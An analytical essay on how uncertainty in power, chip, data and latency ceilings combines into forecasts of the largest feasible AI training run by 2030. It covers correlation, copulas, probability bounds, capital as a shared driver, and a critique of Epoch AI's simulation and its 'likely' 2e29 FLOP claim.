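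Take power and chips, measured in powers of ten. Power has an average of 29.30 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Chips have an average of 29.95. The formula needs a symmetric curve, so a single standard deviation of 0.70 replaces the fitted values of 0.74 below the median and 0.58 above it. With no correlation, t is 1.05 and a is 0.62, which gives Φ(a) = 0.73 and φ(a) = 0.33. Then

E[min] = 29.30 × 0.73 + 29.95 × 0.27 − 1.05 × 0.33 ≈ 29.13

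The geometric mean of the lower of the two ceilings is 0.17 orders of magnitude below that of the power ceiling, a factor of about 1.5.

| Correlation between power and chips | Standard deviation of the difference, t | Chance that power is the lower ceiling | Fall below 29.30 | The same fall as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.28 | 69% | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 73% | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 81% | 0.08 | 1.2 |
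| 0.9 | 0.34 | 97% | 0.004 | 1.01 |

At a correlation of 0.9 the loss nearly disappears, because chips are almost never the lower ceiling. This depends on the chip median being well above the power median. *Moments of extremes of normally distributed values* (Burauskaitė and Aksomaitis, 2003) proves that when the averages are equal, the loss is t divided by √(2π). If the spreads are also equal, the loss is proportional to √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 71% of the loss at zero correlation, and even 0.9 leaves 32%.

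The same factor of √(1 − r) applies to more than two quantities if they have equal averages, spreads and correlations. Burauskaitė and Aksomaitis simulated four and 100 such quantities, and the average extreme changed more steeply with √(1 − r) when there were 100. For four ceilings that all had power's distribution, a correlation of 0.5 would shrink the loss in the geometric mean only from a factor of about 6 to nearly 4. So correlation is least able to offset the loss when several ceilings are about equally tight, which is also when combining them lowers the forecast most.

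By Clark's formula for the lower of two ceilings, their correlation is unimportant if their averages are far apart compared with their spreads. The latency ceiling, for example, is typically two orders of magnitude above the power ceiling. Even a correlation of −1 between them would lower the expected logarithm of the minimum by only about 0.05, so a rough estimate of that correlation is enough. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, used formulas for normal and lognormal variables to look for similar rules of thumb for when analysts can safely leave correlations out.

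For three or more quantities, Clark's method combines two of them, replaces the result with a normal distribution that has the same average and variance, and then combines that with the next. The first step is exact, but later steps are not, because the lower of two normal quantities isn't normal. Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, plotted the true curves for the maximum against the normal substitutes that engineers use to analyse the timing of computer chips. The match was poor when the two standard deviations differed, and it got worse as the difference grew.

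The step-by-step method can still work well. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) uses it to estimate the highest of several uncertain terrain heights. Taking the heights in a different order typically changed the average by less than 0.1% and the standard deviation by less than 0.35%. The training ceilings are harder to handle because the data range is lopsided and much wider than the others, so the figures for all four ceilings were calculated by numerically integrating the fitted curves instead of applying Clark's formula repeatedly.

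### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation of 0.5 only partly describes how the ceilings move together. The full description is a copula, a rule that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution. A copula works with percentiles, so it determines, for example, how often the chip ceiling is in its bottom tenth when the power ceiling is in its own bottom tenth, whatever those tenths are in FLOP. Sklar's theorem shows that any joint distribution can be split into its marginal distributions and a copula.

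The second row of the first table uses a Gaussian copula, which is a common choice. The method works by drawing a set of correlated normal variables, converting each to its percentile, and taking the value of the corresponding ceiling at that percentile. This leaves each ceiling's marginal distribution unchanged.

A different copula can have almost the same correlation. Suppose each scenario depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, all four ceilings sit at the same randomly chosen percentile, and on tails, each ceiling gets its own percentile independently. The correlation between the percentiles of any two ceilings is then 0.5, compared with 0.48 for the Gaussian copula with correlation 0.5.

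The two copulas behave very differently in extreme scenarios. Suppose power turns out to be in the lowest 1% of its range. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance that chips are in their lowest 1% too is about 13%. Under the coin-toss copula it is just over 50%, because heads guarantees it. Statisticians call this tail dependence and measure it with a coefficient, which is the limit of that conditional chance as the 1% shrinks towards zero. *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) surveys ways of estimating it from data. The coefficient is 50% for the coin-toss copula and zero for a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1. Choosing a Gaussian copula therefore means assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that the most extreme shortages rarely happen together.

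Both copulas give a median of about 1.4e29 FLOP for the lowest ceiling. The chance of a 2e29 FLOP run is also similar, at 41% with the coin toss (halfway between 50% and 32%) and 42% with the Gaussian copula. The results differ proportionally more for very large runs. The chance that all four ceilings allow 1e31 FLOP is about 0.7% with the coin toss and 0.4% with the Gaussian copula, compared with 0.01% if the ceilings are independent.

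Two examples can't show that the copula never matters for the median, and nobody has enough past cases of these ceilings to estimate the copula. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) calls linear correlation a natural measure for risks with multivariate normal or closely related distributions, but argues that risk managers need to understand dependence beyond it. Ferson and colleagues explain that one number is enough to describe the dependence between two yes-or-no events, but the dependence between two continuous quantities has infinitely many dimensions.

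### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If the dependence between the ceilings is unknown, one option is to report the full range of answers that the marginal distributions allow. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, argues for this with an example in which two uncertain quantities have medians of 2 and 5, and an analyst wants to know how often their product exceeds 14. A Monte Carlo simulation, the method of random draws that Epoch also used, gives 6.5% if it treats the quantities as independent. But the problem doesn't specify independence, and without that assumption the answer could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

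Analysts sometimes try to cover such a range by rerunning the simulation with every correlation from −1 to 1, but Ferson points out that this can miss part of it. In the example, strong positive dependence only about doubles the 6.5%, so the 25% must come from a more complicated joint distribution. Even zero correlation doesn't imply independence, since infinitely many joint distributions have zero correlation and only one of them is independent. The minimum of several ceilings is easier in one respect, because perfect positive dependence always gives the upper bound.

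Probability bounds analysis extends this approach to whole distributions. Its basic object is a probability box (p-box), a pair of curves that enclose every distribution compatible with what the analyst knows. For the lowest of the four ceilings, the first and last rows of the dependence table are points on those two curves. The p-box can also allow for doubt about the marginal distributions, which widens it.

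It widens considerably if an analyst trusts only the averages and standard deviations and not the shapes of the curves. Papadatos (2014), in *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information*, quotes a result by Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo that gives the highest possible expected maximum in this situation. Turned round for the lower of two quantities, it becomes

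E[min] ≥ (m1 + m2)/2 − ½·√((m2 − m1)² + (s1 + s2)²)

For power and chips, the right-hand side is 28.82, which is 0.48 below the average for power, or a factor of 3. If both ceilings follow normal curves, the largest fall is 0.32, or a factor of about 2, and it occurs when the correlation is −1. A fall of 0.48 requires each ceiling to take only two possible values, which is hardly a realistic forecast of power or chip supply.

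*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) develops a method for models whose marginal distributions and dependence are both partly unknown. Iskandar argues that analysts should defend independence as a claim about the world instead of assuming it for convenience. The method uses a copula where there is evidence for one. Elsewhere, it searches all the joint distributions that fit the marginal information and reports the highest and lowest results.

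Iskandar's example is a decision about how many animals to test in an imported herd. The uncertain inputs are the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak and two measures of the test's accuracy. If all the inputs are independent, the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0% and 47.7%. Assuming nothing about how the test's accuracy is related to the other two inputs widens this range to between 0% and 52.5%.

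In Iskandar's example, changing the assumptions about dependence moved the upper limit by only about five percentage points. Iskandar concludes that these assumptions materially affected the bounds, but the interval was already very wide under independence. Most of its width comes from the infection rate and outbreak cost, for which the model specifies only a minimum, a maximum and a median or average. The example is therefore better evidence that imprecise inputs lead to wide intervals than that dependence was the main source of the uncertainty.

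A common complaint about bounds is that they can be too wide to guide a decision. An importer who learns only that the chance of a large loss is between zero and a half has not learned much. Under these marginal distributions, the chance that a 2e29 training run is feasible is between 10% and 50%. That is enough to decide against planning for the run if a developer requires a better than even chance, but not enough to decide either way if the developer would accept a one-in-four chance.

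Iskandar lists several decision rules that can work with ranges. Under interval dominance, one option beats another only if its worst possible expected result is better than the other's best. This rule is safe but often fails to choose between the options. Choosing the option with the best worst case always gives an answer, but that answer may depend on a joint distribution that nobody believes. For the 2e29 run, the worst case is that power runs short only when chips and data are both plentiful.

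Partial knowledge of the dependence can narrow the bounds a good deal. Ferson and colleagues describe Williamson's suggestion that analysts who can't specify the dependence may still be able to justify calling it positive or negative. Suppose that learning some ceilings are high never makes another less likely to be high. Then the lower bound on the chance that all four are high enough rises to the product of their separate chances, which is its value under independence. A run of 2e29 FLOP now has a 32% to 50% chance of being feasible, and the median of the lowest ceiling is between 1.0e29 and 2e29 FLOP.

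The developer who would accept a one-in-four chance can go ahead based on the 32% figure, without choosing a copula or a correlation. But 32% is a lower limit only if the ceilings don't trade off against each other. If spending on power stations leaves less money for chips, the true figure could be lower.

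## What makes the ceilings rise and fall together?

Much of the money for power and chips comes from the same few companies and their investors. If investors lose confidence in AI before 2030, developers will order fewer chips and sign fewer contracts for electricity. Capital is therefore the most obvious common driver, a cause that moves several ceilings at once. Accounting for it can raise or lower the combined forecast, depending on whether the range for each ceiling already allows for a loss of funding.

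### A model with one driver

Let K be the capital available for AI up to 2030, on a log scale, shifted and rescaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Each ceiling, measured in powers of ten, is then

Xi = mi + bi·K + ei

Here mi is the ceiling's median. The loading bi is how many orders of magnitude the ceiling rises when K rises by 1. The noise ei covers everything else that affects the ceiling, such as a delayed transmission line, and is independent of K and of the noise in the other ceilings.

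The variance of Xi is bi² plus the variance of its noise. Two ceilings have only K in common, so their covariance is bi·bj. Dividing by the standard deviations si and sj gives the correlation:

corr(Xi, Xj) = bi·bj/(si·sj) = √(hi·hj)

where hi = bi²/si² is the share of the ceiling's variance that capital explains, and both loadings are positive. If capital explains half the variance of both power and chips, their correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. If it explains half for power and a tenth for data, the correlation between those two is about 0.22.

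Four ceilings form six pairs, so a forecaster who guesses the correlations directly has to guess six, and some sets of six cannot all hold at once. A forecaster who assumes one shared driver needs only four shares, one per ceiling, and the correlations they imply are always consistent with each other.

In the worked example, the power ceiling has a standard deviation of 0.78 orders of magnitude. If capital explains half its variance, its loading on capital is 0.78 × √0.5, or 0.55. When capital is one standard deviation below average, the median power ceiling falls from 2e29 to about 6e28 FLOP.

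### How much capital matters for each ceiling

An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024, or roughly $17,000 per kilowatt drawn by the chip and its supporting equipment. Epoch AI estimated that a gas power station costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt to build, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions. A developer with enough money for the chips can therefore usually afford the generators too, although money does less to speed up grid connections.

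Chip supply also grows with investment, but less than proportionally. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by 15% a year, while its capacity to process silicon wafers grew by 8% a year. Epoch estimated that if TSMC raised its spending by 50% a year, its capacity could grow by 27% a year. On a log scale, capacity grows a little more than half as fast as spending in both cases. Packaging and memory, which limit AI chip production more than wafers do, may respond differently.

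Developers can buy some data. OpenAI has licensed text from publishers including *The Atlantic* and Vox Media, and a developer can pay for the computation to generate synthetic data. But the data range is wide mostly because of questions that spending doesn't settle, such as how many tokens of text an image is worth.

The latency ceiling depends mostly on hardware design. Engineers can cut delays by putting more chips in each server or connecting groups of chips more directly, and Meta wrote its own version of Nvidia's communication software for the same purpose. Such projects need funding, but a model's layers must still run one after another however much a developer spends.

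The calculations below assume that capital explains half the variance in the power and chip ceilings, a tenth in the data ceiling, and none in the latency ceiling. These shares are illustrative guesses.

### Does the range already include funding risk?

Suppose the range for power, 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, already covers both good and bad funding outcomes, and so do the ranges for chips and data. Adding capital to the model then leaves each range unchanged and only makes the ceilings more likely to be high together or low together. This raises the median of the lowest ceiling, for the reasons given earlier.

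If the ranges assumed steady funding, they have to widen to include uncertainty about capital. If that uncertainty is as large as all the other sources combined, the 80% interval for power grows from 2.0 to 2.8 orders of magnitude. The correlation between power and chips is again 0.5, but the effect on the forecast is different.

| Treatment of funding | 10th percentile of the minimum (FLOP) | Median of the minimum (FLOP) | 90th percentile of the minimum (FLOP) | Chance that 2e29 is feasible |
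|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ceilings, no common driver | 1.3e28 | 1.0e29 | 6e29 | 32% |
| Ranges already include funding risk | 1.4e28 | 1.3e29 | 1.0e30 | 39% |
| Funding risk added, equally likely to help or hurt | 5e27 | 9.5e28 | 1.4e30 | 37% |
| One-in-five chance of a funding collapse added | 9e27 | 8e28 | 5e29 | 27% |

(These are approximations from the fitted curves, not Epoch's figures. The collapse in the last row cuts the power and chip ceilings to a fifth and leaves the other two alone.)

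When all the ceilings rise or fall by the same factor, so does the lowest one. Shared gains and losses of equal size therefore widen the forecast but barely move its median, which is why the third row has almost the same median as the first. A risk that can only lower the ceilings, as in the last row, lowers every percentile.

A forecaster who adds a correlation of 0.5 because funding is uncertain may make the forecast more optimistic when they meant to make it more cautious. If the original ranges ignored the chance of a collapse, correlation alone won't add it.

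Epoch's ranges seem to include some funding risk but not all of it. Its simulation assumes a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data centre power and growth in chip production, on the grounds that large investments in chips would come with large investments in power. That reasoning treats investment as varying within the ranges. But Epoch didn't model investment decisions, and the utility forecasts behind its power range presumably assume that customers keep paying. Epoch's later forecast in *AI in 2030* was similarly conditional. Computation could stay on trend until 2030 "as long as investment keeps growing", and Epoch considered investor sentiment one of the most credible reasons it might fall off trend.

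A better method is to draw capital first. In each trial, the simulation picks a value of K, picks each ceiling from the range for that level of funding, and takes the lowest ceiling. For the power ceiling in the second row of the table, the 80% interval is 4e28 to 1e30 FLOP at average funding and about 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP at one standard deviation below average.

This forces the forecaster to decide what assumptions each range is based on. It also provides a check. If the original power interval of 2e28 to 2e30 was meant to cover all levels of funding, the power draws from many trials should together reproduce it. If they spread wider, the simulation has counted funding twice. A crash is easy to include because only the distribution of K has to change.

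### Money as a fifth ceiling

Another option is to treat a developer's budget as a separate ceiling, equal to the largest run the money could buy. Suppose one developer's budget in 2030 has an 80% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, with the median halfway between them on a log scale. The budget then has about a 70% chance of covering the roughly $200 billion of hardware for the headline run. If the budget is independent of the other ceilings, including it lowers the chance that the headline run is feasible from 32% to 22%.

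Past investment determined how many factories and power stations exist, so investment is a common driver of the other ceilings and matters even when the developer has money left to spend. Modeling investment only as a fifth ceiling would miss this, because that ceiling has an effect only in scenarios where money runs out first.

Capital acts as a driver of the world's chip supply, because whether there will be 100 million H100-equivalents depends on what thousands of investors do over several years. It also acts as a ceiling on any one company, whose budget determines whether it can pay for a fifth of those chips. A model can include both effects, provided that it doesn't count the same missing buyers twice, once by lowering the chip range and again through the budget.

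### Inputs that several ceilings use

Some of the correlation comes from shared inputs rather than money. Epoch's power and chip calculations both depend on the length of the run, the chips' utilisation (the fraction of peak speed they achieve) and one developer's share of the supply. Epoch based the developer's share of power on its share of chips because it had better data on chips.

On a log scale these factors add, so a change in any one of them moves both ceilings by the same amount. Extending a run from four months to eight, for example, doubles both the power ceiling and the chip ceiling. A simulation captures this correlation if it draws the run length once per trial and uses it in both calculations. With separate draws, some trials will combine a two-month run for power with a nine-month run for chips, which is impossible for a single run.

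Epoch's range for run length, 2 to 9 months, has a standard deviation of about 0.25 orders of magnitude, and its range for the share, 16% to 40%, has one of about 0.16. Together they contribute a covariance of 0.09 between the two ceilings. Dividing this by the product of the ceilings' standard deviations, 0.78 and 0.70, gives a correlation of about 0.16. Uncertainty about utilisation would raise it slightly.

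Run length has an even stronger effect on the latency ceiling. Each batch takes longer to process when a model has more layers, but a run needs fewer batches if they are larger. Epoch assumed that layers and batch size both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters, so the two effects cancel, and the number of tokens a run can process grows in proportion to its length. Since FLOP grow as the square of tokens, doubling the length roughly quadruples the latency ceiling. The data ceiling doesn't change, because the amount of text available doesn't depend on how long the run lasts.

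### Spending on one input instead of another

With a fixed budget, a dollar spent on power is a dollar less for chips. In the one-driver model, this makes the noise in one ceiling negatively correlated with the noise in the other once K is known. If r is that correlation, the total becomes

corr(power, chips) = √(hp·hc) + r·√((1 − hp)·(1 − hc))

If capital explains half of each variance and r is −0.4, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Even at r = −1, it falls only to zero. So with these shares and normal distributions, competition between power and chips for money wouldn't lower the chance of a 2e29 run below the 32% it would be if the ceilings were independent.

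Chips and power probably compete only weakly for money, because power is cheap compared with chips. If power infrastructure costs 40% as much as the chips, moving a tenth of the chip budget to power raises spending on power by a quarter. This lowers the chip ceiling by about 0.05 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the ceiling's standard deviation of 0.70.

Developers also move money deliberately. If power allows 1e29 FLOP and chips allow 9e29, a sensible developer shifts money from chips to power. The chip ceiling falls to about 8e29, and the power ceiling might rise to 1.25e29 if supply responds in proportion. The ceilings move in opposite directions, which looks like negative dependence, but the largest feasible run grows by a quarter. Negative correlation lowers the minimum only when each ceiling's range stays fixed, and deliberate reallocation changes the ranges.

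Synthetic data involves a larger trade-off. By Epoch's rough calculation, producing a training set with an existing model would take about as much computation as training the new model on it. A developer who relied on synthetic data would have only half of its power and chips left for training, which lowers both ceilings by 0.3 orders of magnitude. This is worthwhile if data would otherwise limit the run to a tenth of what the chips allow, but not if data are plentiful.

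When power is scarce, developers also have a reason to train for longer. Extending a run from six months to nine raises the power ceiling by half, which offsets part of the shortage. It also raises the chip ceiling, so scenarios with little power will tend to have high chip ceilings.

Epoch argues that developers respond to slow growth in power by training for longer. That implies a negative correlation between run length and power growth, but Epoch's list of correlations gives +0.5. With a positive sign, long runs coincide with abundant power, which widens the range for the power ceiling when the argument implies it should narrow. The list also gives +0.5 for run length and chip production, with the same kind of explanation. The correlation between run length and improvements in chip efficiency, −0.7, does have the sign that its explanation implies.

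### Capital spending in 2026

By late 2026, the money going into AI had grown far beyond what technology companies' own businesses could easily supply. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to spend more than $720 billion on capital expenditure (buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five technology companies at up to $828 billion.

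The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If forecasts for the current year can be off by a factor of 1.5, a forecast for 2030 should allow for a much larger error.

The companies' free cash flow, which is the cash from their operations minus capital expenditure, has shrunk accordingly. In June 2026, Epoch AI analysed the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle and found that their combined capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. It extended each company's trend and expected capital expenditure to overtake operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year.

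Free cash flow turned negative sooner at both companies. Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), but the company still expected to raise its capital spending from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. Meta's also turned negative in the third quarter (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), though the company still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

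Outside investors are covering the difference. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold another $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Five companies had raised $255 billion in shares and debt by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*).

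When these companies could pay for data centres out of profits, a fall in the stock market had little effect on what they could build. A fall now has more effect, and it affects all of them at once because they sell shares and bonds to many of the same investors. This strengthens the case for treating capital as a common driver.

The growth rates also give a rough idea of how uncertain the driver is. If capital spending keeps growing by 70% a year from 2026 to 2030, it will multiply by 8.4. If it slows to the 23% growth of operating cash flow, it will multiply by 2.3. The gap is a factor of 3.6, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. Suppose that gap is about one standard deviation of capital. If power and chips respond in full proportion, the correlation between them is nearly 0.6. If they respond half as strongly, which is close to the historical figure for TSMC's wafers, it is about 0.15. Adding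 the effect of run length and developer's share gives a total between 0.3 and 0.7. (This is an approximation for the worked example, and it ignores trade-offs.)

The leading AI developers have increased their own spending faster still. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on computation has grown 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

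A developer can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. As a leading developer runs out of room to gain share, its ceilings will depend more on total investment.

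There is also good evidence that investors are still willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the $50 billion of infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent about $35 billion for the chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

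That is a reason to doubt that money is the lowest ceiling in the near term, but capital can still move several ceilings together, as the loans show. Separate companies borrowed for the chips and for the data centres, but both sets of loans depend on payments from Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on the chip loans, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the chip debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the part it doesn't, which also ranks lower for repayment. If lenders came to doubt Anthropic's revenue, both chips and data centres would become harder to finance.

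### Lead times

Large projects take longer to pay off, and investors may wait for results before funding the next one. Epoch AI argues in an article on lead times that this will slow the growth of computation. Investors could pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but they would waste a vast sum if the returns disappointed. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase and see how much the resulting models earn before deciding about the next.

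The wait between those decisions grows with the size of the project:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computation | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
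| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds around a year to lead times, though near the end of the article it uses eight months. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing hardware, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, its stock would reach $1 trillion by about 2030, but Epoch expects lengthening lead times to delay this until about 2035. The increase is less than a hundredfold, so adding the delay only once would move the date to about 2032. Epoch's later date comes from adding up delays over successive rounds of investment.

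The argument applies most directly to a developer's whole stock of chips. Training runs could keep growing by 5x a year for another year or two if developers used a larger fraction of their chips for training. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that scale typically takes about two years. Anthropic's lenders were willing to commit money before its revenue surged, which suggests that some investors don't wait for returns.

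In a forecast for 2030, the effect of a funding collapse depends on its date as well as its size, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. An advanced chip factory approved at the end of 2026 would open in late 2030 or 2031, so later funding can add little to the 2030 chip supply through new factories. Money raised in 2027 can still pay for power stations, data centres and factory upgrades, so a collapse that year would lower the power and chip ceilings together. By 2029, most of the factories and power stations for a 2030 run would be finished or nearly finished, and a collapse would mainly leave developers unable to pay for the chips on sale. Funding would then act more like a fifth ceiling than a common driver of the other four.

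## How did Epoch AI combine its four ceilings?

Epoch AI's simulation links some of its inputs, so that a trial with fast growth in chip production usually has fast growth in power supply too. It calculates the power, chip, data and latency ceilings from these inputs. Epoch AI published a range for each ceiling, but the text of the 2024 report gives no range for the lowest of the four, so it doesn't show how often a run of 2e29 FLOP fits under all four.

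### From three guesses to a distribution

Appendix A of the 2024 report describes the simulation. For each input, such as the yearly growth of chip production, the forecasters guessed a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile. They then fitted a metalog distribution, a flexible curve whose formula gives the percentiles directly. In its three-term form, the value at percentile y (written as a fraction, so 0.9 for the 90th) is

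value(y) = a + b·ln(y/(1 − y)) + c·(y − 0.5)·ln(y/(1 − y))

Here a is the median, b sets the spread and c makes the curve lopsided. Three guesses are just enough to fix the three constants:

b = (q90 − q10)/(2·ln 9)

c = (q90 + q10 − 2·q50)/(0.8·ln 9)

For example, Epoch's best guess for the leading company's share of AI chips was 33%, with a range of 20% to 50%. That gives a = 33, b = 6.8 and c = 2.3, which puts the 99th percentile at about 70%. To draw a random share, a computer picks a random y between 0 and 1 and calculates the corresponding share.

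This curve would produce a negative share in about three out of 1,000 draws, so Epoch kept percentages between 0% and 100%. It also kept every growth rate above 1, so an input's growth can slow, but the input can never shrink. The simulation therefore excludes a funding collapse that makes chip production fall from one year to the next.

Epoch fitted curves to the inputs and calculated the shape of each ceiling from them. The worked example fits curves to the finished ceilings instead, so its results can differ somewhat from those Epoch's code would give.

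### Which inputs move together

The simulation joins the inputs with a Gaussian copula and reads each input's value from its metalog curve.

Epoch specified the strength of each link as a Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between two inputs' percentiles. To produce a Spearman correlation of ρ, the normal variables behind the copula must have a slightly higher correlation, 2·sin(π·ρ/6). For example, the normal variables must have a correlation of 0.52 to produce a Spearman correlation of 0.5, and 0.72 to produce 0.7.

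The appendix lists nine correlated pairs. Growth in US data centre power has a correlation of 0.5 with both growth in chip production and the size of the largest single campus, and 0.3 with the bandwidth between data centres. The internet's stocks of text, images and video correlate at 0.7 with each other, since a large stock of one suggests large stocks of the others. Run length, as noted above, has a correlation of 0.5 with both growth in power and growth in chip production, and −0.7 with improvements in chip efficiency.

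None of the nine pairs connects the stock of data to power or chips. When AI companies have a lot of money in this simulation, they get more power and chips but no more data.

### A choice inside the power ceiling

The power calculation contains its own small version of the problem of combining ceilings. A developer who spreads a run over several regions needs enough electricity and also enough bandwidth to keep the sites in step. Epoch expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. It took the lower of the limits set by distributed power and bandwidth. But a developer can also train at a single large campus, so Epoch then took the higher of that result and the single-campus limit:

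power ceiling = max(min(distributed power, bandwidth), single campus)

Taking a maximum has the opposite effect to taking a minimum. A developer with two uncertain options can use whichever turns out better, so the median of the better outcome is at least as high as the median of either option.

Fitting normal curves to Epoch's ranges gives a rough estimate of how much each step matters, though the resulting medians are not Epoch's own figures. Distributed power alone has a median of 2e29 FLOP. If all the inputs are independent, the bandwidth limit lowers the median to about 1.8e29, and the option of a single campus, with a range of 1e28 to 3e29, then raises it to about 2.4e29. Under perfect positive dependence, neither step changes the median, because the distributed power limit is always below the bandwidth limit and above the single-campus limit. Epoch's published range was 2e28 to 2e30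 both before and after these steps.

The chip calculation has a nested minimum too. It caps AI chip production at what TSMC's total output of advanced wafers allows, although Epoch found that this cap had no significant effect by 2030.

### The sign on run length

The two positive correlations for run length don't fit Epoch's explanation that scarcity leads to longer runs. The positive signs could be misprints in the table, but the published ranges suggest that the code uses them too.

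At Epoch's central values for chip efficiency and utilisation, 2 GW for two months yields 2e28 FLOP, and 45 GW for nine months yields 2e30. Those are exactly the ends of Epoch's FLOP range for the power ceiling. If power and run length were independent, the two lowest values or the two highest would rarely occur together, so the range would be narrower unless other inputs widened it.

Uncertainty about future chip efficiency could widen the power range in that way. The chip range is a cleaner test, because a count of H100-equivalents already allows for faster chips. Epoch's count varies by a factor of 20 and its run length by a factor of 4.5. If both are lognormal, the 80% interval for their product spans a factor of about 50 with a correlation of +0.5, about 30 with no correlation, and about 14 with −0.5. The published chip ceiling spans a factor of 50, so the simulation probably used a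 positive correlation, although this check attributes all the uncertainty in chip numbers to production growth and ignores uncertainty in utilisation.

Reversing the sign would barely change the medians of the power and chip ceilings but would narrow both intervals, to roughly 4e28 to 1e30 FLOP for power and roughly 2e29 to 3e30 FLOP for chips.

Correcting the sign would raise the combined forecast a little, since the forecast depends on the low end of each range. If the ceilings are independent, the median of the lowest one would rise from 1.0e29 to about 1.3e29 FLOP, and the chance that a 2e29 run is feasible would rise from 32% to about 36%. These figures are again approximations from fitted curves. The median would still be below 2e29.

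### What the headline figure means

After discussing the bottlenecks one at a time, Epoch wrote that "when considered together" they imply that runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would be feasible. The accompanying chart shows an interval for each ceiling. Because the simulation draws the inputs jointly, Epoch could also use it to record the lowest ceiling in each trial and calculate how often that ceiling exceeds 2e29 FLOP. The appendix describes how the simulation produces each of the four ceilings, but not this step.

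Given the published ranges, the probability that the run is feasible can't be much above 50%, because power alone allows it only about half the time. The calculation for bandwidth and single campuses would raise the chance that power allows the run to 56% at most, before accounting for limits on chips or data. Such a probability is hard to reconcile with "likely", let alone "very likely".

The number first appears in the body of the 2024 report as a projection of demand, which extends the historical trend to 2030. Epoch then worked out that a run of that size would need about 6 GW, less than the 8 GW it expected the leading developer to have. The median chip and data ceilings left more room. "Feasible" therefore makes most sense as meaning that the historical trend fits under the central estimate of every ceiling, which doesn't give the run an even chance of fitting under all four.

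### Can "likely" be defended?

Epoch described its estimate of each supply as conservative, and several of its choices support that. It left out synthetic data, power stations beyond those in existing forecasts, and any electricity that cloud companies might shift from other computing to AI. Its power range covers only the United States, although Epoch noted that developers might prefer other countries. It also assumed that arithmetic would stay at 8-bit precision, even though researchers had already demonstrated training at 4 bits.

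Fixed ranges also don't capture how developers can adapt, such as by moving money, extending the run or training a larger model on the same data. Epoch estimated that a developer could depart from the 20-to-1 rule by a factor of up to 3,000 before additional scale became a tenth as effective at improving the model.

Chip supply has slack as well. Epoch estimated that the chip ceiling would be 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP if TSMC devoted all its most advanced production lines to AI chips until 2030. The bottom of that range is five times the headline run.

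Epoch didn't define "likely", but the UN's climate panel uses it for a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" for at least 90%. In the worked example with independent ceilings, a 2e29 run would be "likely" in this sense only if Epoch's ranges were so conservative that every ceiling was about 4 times higher than published. It would be "very likely" only if every ceiling was about 15 times higher. Under perfect positive dependence, the factors are about 2 and 10.

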